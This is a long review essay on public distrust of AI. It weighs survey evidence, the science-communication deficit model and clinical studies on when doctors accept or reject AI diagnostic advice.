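In Britain, too, organisations uncovered evidence that no individual could have uncovered alone. Liberty Investigates and the Guardian obtained the documents about the police threshold, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch used freedom of information law to get the South Wales figures. Such work requires organisations with the money and skill to pursue it. Paaßen and colleagues note that only a few campaign groups and critical researchers are available to piece together evidence of discrimination from individual people's experiences.

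People who can refuse to use an AI system may still disadvantage their group by refusing. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) describes this problem in voice assistants that misunderstand certain accents and dialects. Speakers give up on the assistant, so its developers receive fewer corrections and less recorded speech from them. The assistant then performs worse for those speakers, which gives them more reason to avoid it. The paper treats their mistrust as a rational response to risk, not a defect in their attitudes. They don't owe the developer their patience or their data. If the developer wants them back, it will have to pay for good recordings of their speech, on terms they accept, and improve the product before asking them to rely on it again.

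## The argument that distrust comes from poor communication

Knowles, Richards and Kroeger found an explanation of distrust in the general literature on trust in AI, which is that people may distrust a sound product because nobody has shown them that it works. A voice assistant that misunderstands people is a different case, because its developer has to improve it before asking them to trust it.

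Suppose a hospital uses a program to help read breast scans. It has compared the program with its radiologists on thousands of old scans, and the program missed fewer cancers. A patient has never heard of this comparison and would not know how to judge it if she had. She has seen films about murderous robots and news reports about chatbots that invent facts. She has probably not seen a report about a scan that was read correctly, since editors rarely publish those. She asks the hospital not to use the program on her scan, which slightly raises her risk of a missed cancer. Her distrust isn't fitting, since the program is reliable and the hospital takes good care of its patients. If the hospital gave her evidence she could assess, she would probably change her mind and be better off. People who hold the communication view think much of the public's distrust of AI resembles hers.

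Some evidence supports this argument. Statistical scores often beat professionals' judgement, as Chouldechova points out, and people trust information less just because it is labelled as AI's. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), participants rated their trust in text written by a language model at 4.07 out of 5 when it was attributed to a human professional, and 3.87 when it was attributed to AI. The gap is small, though, and a score of 3.87 hardly amounts to distrust.

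The public is also wrong about some facts. King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare* reports that people guessed, on average, that 39% of GPs use AI in clinical decisions, when the true figure is 8%. A patient who worries that her doctor leaves decisions to a machine could often stop worrying if she learned the truth.

AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than the general public. In US figures from Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 84% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of all adults. For schools, the figures were 61% and 24%. Knowledge may explain part of this gap, but experts also tend to earn their living from AI and are seldom flagged by fraud-detection programs.

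### Better evidence or better advertising

A weaker claim, easily confused with this view, is that AI needs better advertising. In August 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, criticised the industry on a podcast for dwelling on extinction and job losses while failing to explain the benefits of AI. According to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026), he would rather present AI as a source of personal freedom that helps people start small businesses. TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem* quotes Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as saying that the industry does "a terrible job of marketing our benefits". Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, uses the history of airline advertising to argue that a company does worse by mentioning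 a fear about itself than by saying nothing.

None of this would help the patient judge the hospital's program. She could hear that AI may one day cure diseases and still not know how many cancers this program misses. She could also believe in the benefits but expect other people to get them. Such advertising would work as well for a bad program as for a good one, so any trust it produced would not be evidence that the program was good. Gioino's airline lesson may be sound advice for selling tickets, but airlines can say little about safety in their advertisements because investigators publish the causes of crashes and regulators can ground unsafe planes. If a company stopped discussing the dangers of its AI and nobody else could investigate them, it would keep people's confidence by leaving them uninformed about those dangers.

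Others who want to change the message about AI also want changes beyond communication. In the conference slides *More fear than hope*, Simperl (2026) observes that the public pays far less attention to AI than specialists do, and that the messages reaching people, especially women, are mostly about risks. She proposes "different narratives", but also new ways of working with AI and tools that make everyone better. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* calls the gap between the British government's optimism and public attitudes a serious problem. In the institute's poll with Ipsos, 39% of adults saw AI as a risk for the economy and 20% as an opportunity, and 38% named lack of trust as a barrier to adoption. The institute wants more trust partly to speed up adoption, but it says AI will bring benefits only if it is designed and deployed carefully.

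Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, gave a different explanation in August 2026. According to Common Dreams (2026), he thinks Americans are wary of large technology companies because they believe the companies are always "cooking up some new way to screw them over". In TechRadar's headline, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*, the suspicion falls on governments. In both versions, people doubt the intentions of whoever controls the AI, and listing its benefits doesn't address that doubt.

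### Cues of trustworthiness

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, study how to communicate trustworthiness but don't promise that doing so will reduce distrust. They start from the fact that users can't see directly how trustworthy a system is, so they judge it from cues. A cue is any information in the system that can contribute to this judgement, such as an accuracy figure, an explanation, a certificate or the look of the screen. It may reflect the system's ability, the intentions behind it, or the soundness of the process it uses to reach results.

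Users with enough knowledge and motivation may examine a cue carefully. Others fall back on rules of thumb. Some of these are reasonable, such as relying on a certificate from a competent regulator. Others have little to support them, such as assuming that a program is capable because it can explain itself. Liao and Sundar therefore call a cue "warranted" only if it meets three conditions:

- **Truthfulness:** the people who made the system use the cue without intending to deceive.
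- **Relevance:** the cue reflects the system's ability, the intentions behind it or the soundness of its process.
- **Calibration:** the cue leads the intended users to trust the system about as much as they should.

Liao and Sundar would check the third condition with an experiment that Alon Jacovi and colleagues proposed, in which the researcher varies the system's quality and sees whether users' trust rises and falls with it.

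Liao and Sundar illustrate their approach with HealthChecker, an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses from a user's symptoms. Its makers have in mind Eric, a patient who likes new technology but knows little about medicine or AI, and Jessie, a doctor who is cautious about AI. An explanation of a diagnosis might work well for Jessie, who can compare it with what she knows about the disease. Eric might assume the app is competent just because it gives an explanation. The makers may therefore have to give him something else when he first opens the app, such as a plain statement of how often it is wrong.

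Dishonest developers can copy most cues, so Liao and Sundar recommend favouring expensive ones, such as certification by an established review board. They borrow the idea from evolutionary theories of costly signalling, in which a signal stays reliable because individuals without the relevant quality can't afford to send it. Suppose displaying a certificate is worth *B* to any developer, and that getting it costs a trustworthy developer *c*₁ and an untrustworthy one *c*₂. The certificate tells the two apart only if

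*c*₁ < *B* < *c*₂

If *B* is €4 million, a developer with a sound product might pay €1 million for the tests, while one with a poor product would have to spend €6 million rebuilding it to pass, so only the first would seek the certificate. But if the reviewers look only at paperwork, which costs every developer €3 million, both will buy the certificate and users won't be able to tell from it which product is sound.

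An expensive cue is not necessarily a reliable sign that a product deserves trust. Liao and Sundar count as expense any investment that a developer must make to present a cue convincingly, including time spent on documentation, and a rich company with a poor product can afford a lot of documentation. A cue is reliable when developers whose products don't deserve trust must invest more to display it, which usually requires an independent check. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that expensive cues could also push out small firms, and that policy on these cues needs a more careful account of resources and motives.

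Liao and Sundar's account supports the communication view only in a limited way, for two reasons. First, they want cues to calibrate trust, so good cues would lower trust in bad systems as readily as they raised it in good ones, and they worry a good deal about people who trust AI too much. Second, they deal only with trust in the AI model and deliberately set aside trust in the company, so even perfect cues of this kind might not reduce distrust of companies.

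### Whether frightening stories are to blame

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) looks like good evidence that frightening stories fill a gap in what the public knows. Cave and his colleagues begin with the concern that communication about AI is going wrong, and cite a House of Lords committee that called many hopes and fears about it "out of kilter with reality". They surveyed 1,078 British adults and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% gave a plausible account, 25% mentioned robots, and 7.7% spontaneously expressed anxiety, often in a word or two, such as "creepy".

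The survey then described eight possible futures, four hopeful and four frightening, without saying which were which. People rated each on a scale from concerned to excited. Their reactions to the hopeful ones were as follows:

| Hopeful future | Excited | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes daily life easier | 29% | 13% |
| AI medicine lets people live forever | 25% | 21% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 11% | 30% |
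| AI strengthens the country's military | 17% | 34% |

Two of the four hopeful futures worried more people than they excited. Cave and colleagues infer that many people recognise the situation behind a story, such as AI taking over more of what humans do, and react to that situation however the story presents it. This counts against the view that more cheerful stories would calm the public.

In the same survey, 61.8% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Asked why, some cited their age or lack of expertise, but others thought that nobody in charge wanted their opinion. One wrote that "politicians and business never listen," a complaint that ignorance of the technology doesn't explain.

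Cave and colleagues propose research on whether less extreme stories would help with the public's fears, including stories about real, current uses of AI and stories in which ordinary people have some control and involvement. They don't conclude that new stories would remove those fears, and they say that anyone who wants to introduce AI will have to contend with them. A story about control would make matters worse in the long run if people believed it and then found that they had no control.

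### Whether knowledge and experience raise trust

When Cave and colleagues did their survey, hardly anyone had talked to capable chatbots. Millions of people have since used them for years. If distrust comes mostly from unfamiliarity with reliable technology, people who know AI better and use it more often should trust it more.

American opinion has not followed this pattern. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of adults call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Fewer adults than in 2023 think AI does worse than humans at driving (down seven points), financial advice (down six) and medical advice (down five). Yet between 2025 and 2026 the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, and the share with at least some trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. Adults under 30 changed most. The share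 of them with at least some trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20%, and 47% now think AI does more harm than good.

These figures don't show a long decline. In 2023, 40% of people already thought that AI did more harm than good, and trust in businesses is still a little higher than it was then. People also rated their own knowledge, which is much less reliable than testing it. But the figures show that Americans can think better of AI's abilities without trusting the companies that use it.

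Other surveys show the same pattern. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that AI use kept rising while seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust in the United States. In a February Economist/YouGov poll (2026), 63% of Americans had used AI, but 58% trusted it little or not at all. Britain's Office for National Statistics (2026) found that the share of people who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 14% in November 2023 to 27% in June 2026, while the share who agreed stayed about the same (38% and then 36%). The share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell by ten points, so more experience with AI seems to have made undecided people pessimistic more often than hopeful.

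International comparisons give more support to the communication view. Stanford HAI's data show that trust in AI is higher in countries where more people use it at work. India and Nigeria rank highest on both, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic rank low. Experience may build trust, but people who already trust AI are also more willing to use it. According to Morning Consult, distrust is concentrated almost entirely in the rich English-speaking countries, while average net trust in Africa, Asia and South America is around +50 points. People everywhere use much the same chatbots, so differences in reliability can't explain this contrast. News coverage might explain it, but so might people's hopes for their country's economy or their experience of large technology companies.

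CBS News suggests that young Americans are somewhat less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs because they are more familiar with it. Gallup found the same age difference, but it was narrowing. In 2025, 62% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, compared with 75% of those aged 45 to 59. A year later the figures were 75% and 84%, so if familiarity had reassured young adults, its effect was weakening.

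Studies that teach people about AI give better evidence, because they can measure trust before and after. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had 141 participants play the part of a language model going through training. They scored 55.2 on a scale of AI literacy afterwards, while the 133 people in the comparison group scored 51.4. Trust fell significantly in both groups, which the paper explains by saying that both had learned about the limitations of AI. The extra literacy therefore probably didn't cause the fall, but it didn't prevent it either.

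*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied people who use language models to find health information. Those who knew least about how the models work trusted them most and were the most certain about when to rely on them. If distrust came from poor communication, we would expect these people to trust the models least. Information about the risks brought their trust closer to that of better-informed participants. However, only the well-informed participants became more confident about when to rely on the models after learning about the risks, which suggests that a warning is hard to use without some background knowledge.

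*Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) describes a workshop where young adults of colour helped design AI for mental health support. Participants' average trust in what chatbots tell them fell from 3.33 to 2.92 out of 5, while their general attitude to AI improved from 3.23 to 3.59. Before-and-after figures from one workshop can't establish much, but the two changes are compatible, since a person may come to see more uses for AI and also learn not to take a chatbot's advice on faith. Danish surveys cited by Lucau and colleagues show a roughly similar pattern. In one, the share of Danes with a positive attitude to AI rose from 37% to 46% between 2024 and 2026. In another, an index of AI literacy rose to 0.56 by late 2025 while an index of trust remained at 0.41.

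Different kinds of knowledge may also have opposite effects. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes a study in which general digital literacy increased trust in medical AI but AI literacy reduced it, because people who understood AI were more aware of its risks. It also cites a two-wave panel study in the United States, Spain and Chile, in which AI literacy affected trust in AI-generated news only through people's attitudes. In an international survey of teachers, those with a deeper understanding of AI saw more benefits and more reasons for concern. They also reported better calibrated trust, although people can misjudge this. The paper concludes that literacy recalibrates trust instead of simply raising it.

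Someone who holds the communication view can accept this conclusion but reply that courses in AI literacy mostly teach people what can go wrong with AI in general, so they naturally make people more cautious. The courses rarely give people good evidence that a particular system works. Providing such evidence has sometimes had more favourable results, as in the experiment where people chose an AI's ethical advice more often once they could see its quality. This reply is fair, but it supports only the narrower claim that people may trust a particular system more when they see good evidence that it works. It does not support the idea that the public would trust AI if people understood it.

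### What the polls measure

People who blame poor communication often cite polls showing how unpopular AI is. The best-known figures come from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 52% felt more concerned than excited about AI and 9% felt more excited than concerned. In 2021, about twice as many people were more concerned as were more excited. Roser compared five surveys that used random samples and asked different questions, and in all of them more people had a negative view than a positive one.

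However, people can be concerned about AI without distrusting it. A translator who is sure that an AI system translates accurately and that its makers are honest may be very concerned for those reasons, because the system could replace her. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Roser cites, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Some of them may distrust AI companies, but others may think the technology is hard for even careful people to control.

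Doubts about accuracy are less widespread. In a survey of 1,099 Americans around the start of April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked how much people trusted AI to do four things:

| Trust AI to... | A great deal or a fair amount | Not much or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Provide accurate information | 47% | 45% |
| Create original ideas | 38% | 52% |
| Make unbiased decisions | 32% | 56% |
| Make ethical decisions | 23% | 64% |

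YouGov recruits its respondents from an online panel that people volunteer to join. Roser left such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly biased, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. The differences between questions are more dependable, since the same people answered all four. Americans were evenly divided on whether AI gives accurate information, but those who would not trust it with ethical decisions outnumbered those who would by nearly three to one. Better evidence of accuracy would do little to increase trust in AI's ethical decisions, because a system can get all its facts right and still treat people badly.

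The people who run technology companies fare worse. In November 2026, 33% of Americans had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, the lowest share for any group Pew asked about (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*). When CNBC asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine tech leaders to act responsibly on AI, at least 65% said no for each one, according to TechSpot. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35% trusting him, followed by Altman with 31%. In Britain, three in five people aren't fans of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*), though YouGov found tobacco and gambling firms far more unpopular (*How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*).

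The comparison with tobacco is useful because nobody thinks tobacco companies are unpopular for communicating their product's reliability badly. People can also distrust a company more as its product gets better at something they don't want. If a bank's software became more accurate at finding customers who would tolerate higher fees, evidence of its accuracy would give those customers another reason to distrust the bank.

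Political loyalty also affects opinions of AI companies. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and twelve points higher by May 2026. Members of both parties can use the same ChatGPT, so its reliability can't explain why their opinions diverged. Hearing different things about the company might explain it, but so might different views of its relations with the government. The parties differ less in their concern about AI as a whole. In Pew's survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans felt more concerned than excited.

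### The deficit model in science communication

Scientists and the public had a similar dispute over distrust of science decades ago. In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, told scientists in its report *The Public Understanding of Science* that they had a duty to communicate with the public. Many supporters of this work assumed that people were wary of science because they knew too little about it, and that teaching them more would win their support. Critics named this assumption the deficit model.

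Some evidence supports this argument. *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures* (Allum et al., 2008) combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science had more favourable attitudes to it, though differences in knowledge could explain only a small part of the differences in attitude. Teaching people about a particular technology can also help. In *Modifying Attitudes about Modified Foods* (McPhetres et al., 2019), people who learned about the science of genetic modification over several weeks became more favourable to genetically modified food.

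On politically divisive subjects, knowledge can deepen disagreement. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 Americans about climate change. Those who knew most about science were slightly less worried on average, although the deficit model implies that they should have been the most worried, in line with the experts. Among people with an egalitarian outlook, greater scientific literacy went with slightly more concern, while among those who favoured hierarchy and free markets it went with less. Kahan and colleagues suggest that people use their knowledge to defend their group's position. The growing gap between Democrats' and Republicans' opinions of OpenAI suggests that something similar could happen with AI.

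The sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, is a better guide to distrust of institutions. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the Cumbrian hills. Officials first told farmers there was nothing to worry about, then banned the sale of sheep for three weeks, then extended the ban indefinitely. The scientists had assumed that caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, but the contamination lasted far longer in the acid, peaty soil of the hills. They also did not consult the farmers, and gave advice that made little sense to anyone who knew hill farming. Many farmers came to suspect that the authorities were covering up older contamination from the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant.

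These farmers' distrust came mostly from watching experts make confident statements, get them wrong and ignore local knowledge. Many of the farmers probably didn't understand radiation, but better leaflets about caesium would not have helped with the distrust. Wynne argued that the scientists also needed to learn, both about the farms and about how uncertain their own conclusions were.

The evidence on AI is similar. General knowledge of AI has a weak and variable effect on trust, and people's opinions of the institutions involved seem to matter more. Lucau and colleagues report a strong link between trust in AI and confidence in its developers and regulation. This link is partly true by definition, because that confidence is much of what we mean by trust in AI. Still, it gives companies no reason to expect that explaining neural networks will win people over.

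### What better communication could change

Communication can correct factual mistakes, so it could reduce distrust that depends on them. People who think that GPs use AI five times as often as they really do, or who judge a scan-reading program by what they have read about chatbots, may distrust their doctors less once they know better. But some of the 45% of Americans who doubt that AI provides accurate information are not mistaken, because they have a weak chatbot in mind or have caught a good one making things up. Accurate information would lead some people to trust AI more and others, such as the uninformed users of health chatbots, to trust it less. The public could end up trusting AI no more than before overall, but trusting the right systems.

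Doubts about a company's intentions are harder to remove, because a dishonest company would give the same assurances as an honest one. A company can still show its intentions by doing something that a dishonest company would have more to lose by doing, such as promising compensation for any harm its system causes, or giving outsiders the right to inspect its records and publish what they find. But the promise or the inspection is then people's reason for trust, and communication only tells them about it, so a company that has made no such commitment can't give them this kind of reason by communicating better.

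Better communication can do least about concerns that do not come from mistaken beliefs. An office worker may fear that her employer will replace her with software. Altman's suggestion that AI will help people start small businesses does not address that fear, because she may not want a business and she may be right about her employer. In YouGov's April survey, 75% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, which describing the technology's benefits would not provide.

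Institutions can also communicate by listening, which could address some of the distrust that information can't. Most of the people whom Cave and colleagues surveyed felt that they had no influence on AI, and some thought that nobody would ask them. An institution could ask them and change its plans in response. The hospital with the scan-reading program might learn this way that its patient has read the comparison with the radiologists, believes it, and no longer worries about missed cancers, but suspects that the hospital will sell her scans to the company that made the program. To address that suspicion, the hospital would have to make a binding commitment not to sell them and let somebody check that it keeps it.

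## When distrust is mistaken, and how to fit it to the case

The patient who suspects that the hospital will sell her scans may be right and still act on her suspicion badly. If she refused to let the program read her scan, she would give up some accuracy without protecting her data, because the hospital will store the scan whoever reads it. Her distrust would have the wrong target, the program instead of the hospital. It would have the wrong scope if she decided that every medical AI company was after her data, and the wrong degree if she treated a possible sale as certain. It could also continue after the reasons for it had gone, for example if she still suspected the hospital after it had bound itself not to sell and inspectors had confirmed each year that it hadn't.

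When people distrust the wrong target, whoever is responsible often escapes blame. Suppose a program correctly estimates that a man has a 4% chance of cancer, and the hospital's managers have decided that anyone below 5% waits three months for an appointment. If his tumour grows while he waits, he may blame the algorithm, but a more accurate program would have left him waiting just as long. Claimants make the same mistake if they blame a fraud model for an agency's policy of stopping payments before anyone has checked the case. If a complaint would still apply even with a perfect model, its proper target is whoever set the policy.

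People can easily misjudge how widely their distrust should apply because "AI" covers so many different systems. A lawyer who has caught a chatbot inventing court cases has learned something about chatbots but very little about a program that looks for tumours.

### What clinicians lose by rejecting good advice

Most of the evidence on errors of degree comes from medicine, where researchers can compare each decision with a known diagnosis. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees at a hospital in Seoul diagnosed 100 images of eardrums, then did so again three months later with a program's predictions. The program alone got the main diagnosis right for 95 images. With its help, the professors' accuracy rose from 78.7% to 89.7%, and the senior trainees' from 65.0% to 93.8%. The professors had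 been the most accurate group without help but ended up behind the senior trainees. When the program contradicted their original diagnosis, the professors accepted its answer 66% of the time, compared with 84% for the senior trainees.

Across all 13 clinicians, the program's answer differed from the original diagnosis 499 times. Clinicians accepted the program's answer in 395 of these cases and were right 95.9% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. The published totals imply that the program was right in at least 55 of those 104 cases, so clinicians would have made more correct diagnoses by accepting its answer. The test was easy for the program, though, because the researchers kept only images on which two specialists agreed. The professors' caution might work better on harder images.

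Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found much stronger resistance. They showed 223 dermatologists 24 pictures of skin lesions and told them, accurately, that the AI was right 80% of the time. The dermatologists judged each lesion, saw the AI's judgment and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 65%, although they would have scored 79% by copying the AI every time. When their first judgment was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the right answer only 10% of the time. They resisted 86% of the bad advice that contradicted a correct judgment, but mainly because they resisted nearly all advice.

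Other studies have found similar results. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disease of the gullet, examiners disregarded a correct suggestion from the AI and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of cases. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two did better alone. This shortfall was largest where the AI alone did better than people alone. *RareLens* (2026) reports an extreme example from the care of rare diseases. The AI alone managed 21.3% of cases successfully from beginning to end, physicians with its help 10.0%, and physicians alone 0.8%. The physicians had committed to an assessment before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change their own.

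None of this proves that distrust was the cause, because a doctor can also ignore advice out of haste, pride or a sense that she will have to answer for the decision. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that people with negative attitudes to AI agreed with its advice less often, but it found no study of whether those attitudes affected performance. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a trial with 101 physicians, some of those who had access to AI did not use it, so they had no advice to reject. Those who used it did better, but they had chosen to use it and may have differed from the others in other ways.

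### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human who made similar mistakes.

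In 2018 the same three researchers reported that people were much readier to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Experienced forecasters, however, discounted the algorithm's advice and were less accurate as a result, much like the professors in Seoul.

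Seeing an AI make errors doesn't always put people off relying on it. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people sorted images with advice from a pretend AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, dropped in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%. After it recovered, participants did as well with its help as they had before the drop. Peters and Scharlau suggest that the occasional early errors may have softened the effect of the later ones.

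### How distrust keeps itself going

Experience does not reliably correct mistaken distrust. The philosopher Karen Jones argued in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996) that trust and distrust, like emotions, affect what we notice and how we interpret it, and so resist contrary evidence. D'Cruz has similarly warned that people who distrust someone tend to avoid that person and to see hostility in innocent conduct. If a hospital publishes its program's errors, a distrustful patient may assume it is hiding worse ones, but she may also take silence as proof that her distrust is justified. She can guard against this by deciding in advance what the hospital could do to change her mind. If she can't think of anything, her distrust no longer depends on what the hospital does.

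People who avoid an AI system can go on distrusting it by mistake, even if they interpret everything they see fairly. Suppose 100 doctors each try a diagnostic aid that is right 90% of the time, and each gives it up if it errs in either of the first two cases. On average, 19 will give it up (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). In their experience it fails at least half the time, and they will never see the results that would correct this impression. The other 81 keep using it and can find out if it gets worse. Misplaced trust is therefore easier to discover than misplaced distrust, provided that failures are visible, which a missed cancer may not be for years.

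Doctors who can't avoid a program at least keep receiving evidence about it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. The falling rate alone doesn't show whether they had learned that the program was good or had stopped checking it so carefully.

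It is also unclear whether distrust persists in the laboratory after the reasons for it are gone. Peters and Scharlau asked participants five times how much they trusted and distrusted the advice. According to the paper's discussion, trust fell and distrust rose as the advice got worse, and neither recovered when the advice improved. The abstract reports changes in the opposite directions, so this is weak evidence that distrust persists.

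### What misplaced trust costs

However, experiments with bad advice show that trusting a good program more can lead doctors to accept its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. A real product would probably make fewer errors, but doctors who had seen it do well might be just as unprepared for them.

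Reassuring features can make people more willing to accept an AI's advice without making them better at judging it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with help from a language model. Physicians who were initially wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% when it did not. But those who were initially right resisted incorrect advice 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% when it did not.

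*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people accepted the most bad advice when their trust was at 9 or 10, the top of the scale, and rejected the most good advice when it was below 5. A hospital therefore can't expect good decisions if it makes either trust or distrust the default. Which error is worse depends on how accurate the program and the doctor are, and on how much each kind of mistake harms the patient.

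### A worked example of calibration

Suppose a program reports whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour, and gets 80 right. A doctor working alone would get 65 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right about 52 scans and both are wrong about 7. They disagree about the other 41, where the program is right about 28 and the doctor about 13. Her score with the program depends on how she handles these disagreements.

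| What the doctor does | Good advice accepted (of 28) | Bad advice rejected (of 13) | Correct diagnoses (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 28 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 13 | 65 |
| Rejects nearly everything | 3 | 11 | 66 |
| Rejects selectively, with little skill | 18 | 8 | 78 |
| Rejects selectively, with more skill | 25 | 9 | 86 |
| Rejects only bad advice | 28 | 13 | 93 |

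The third row uses roughly the dermatologists' rates of accepting and rejecting advice, and the fourth uses roughly the 46 physicians' rates. Rejecting advice helps only if the doctor is right more often than the program in the cases where she rejects it. In the fourth row, she rejects 10 pieces of good advice to avoid 8 pieces of bad advice, and does slightly worse than if she had accepted everything. In the fifth, she rejects only 3 pieces of good advice to avoid 9 pieces of bad advice, and does better.

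*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By this definition, a doctor who accepts all advice isn't relying on it appropriately, even though she scores 80. But if she can't tell good advice from bad, trying to would only lower her score. It would be better to send the 41 disputed scans to a colleague. If the colleague picked the right answer for three-quarters of them, the score would rise to about 83.

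The table treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a tumour is much worse than ordering a needless biopsy, the doctor might sensibly accept every warning from the program and double-check every all-clear.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, offers a way to decide which advice to question. He proposes that people defer to an AI system with a well-established advantage over them unless one of these conditions holds:

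- The question lies outside the field in which others have validated the system.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
- The user knows something relevant that the system probably didn't take into account.

A doctor who knows that a dark patch on a scan is a scar from an operation meets the last condition. The third condition is easier to abuse, because people tend to think they are comparably reliable. When the junior trainees in Seoul rejected the program's answer, their own answer was right in only 8 of 48 cases.

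### Whether it helps to be told to distrust

Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, argue that selective rejection requires some distrust. Lowering people's trust would make them rely less on good and bad advice alike, which moves them towards the second row of the table. To avoid only the bad advice, they need to notice reasons not to rely on it in a particular case. Peters and Visser think a "healthy amount of distrust" would help, and cite psychological experiments in which distrustful people thought more creatively and remembered more. They want users to be critical of an AI's outputs without refusing to use it. This is closer to vigilance than to full distrust, because it doesn't require a low opinion of the AI, just as a pilot can read back every instruction to air traffic control without thinking badly of the controller.

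A later experiment by Peters and Scharlau tested this idea. Some participants read instructions that told them to be cautious, to use their intuition and to decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The others read only that it was generally good but could err. The cautious instructions didn't improve performance. People who read them gained slightly less from good advice, and bad advice harmed them about as much as it did the others.

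Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more success. Their 175 students sorted imaginary tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. The AI gave wrong advice on 10 of 60 samples, all with the same proportion of dark to light cells. Students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of these samples. Those who had read that 80% were correct misclassified 20%, and those who had read neither misclassified 29%. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and only in the later trials with AI. The warning didn't reduce accuracy on the other samples. In a third experiment, with a more general warning, students who had the AI's help still made more errors than students who worked without it.

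The two experiments may disagree because their tasks differed in difficulty. The students could see for themselves which colour predominated, so a warning gave them a reason to look. Many of Peters and Scharlau's participants couldn't reliably sort the images on their own, so doubting the advice gave them no better way to decide. If so, a warning helps only people who can check the advice.

### How researchers measure distrust

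Most researchers measure distrust with questionnaires, when they measure it at all. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the most widely used one in 2000, before today's AI existed. Scharowski and colleagues tested it in a validation study published at FAccT in 2025. Each participant watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, with one system behaving well and the other badly. In the videos of bad behavior, the chatbot gave wrong answers, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian.

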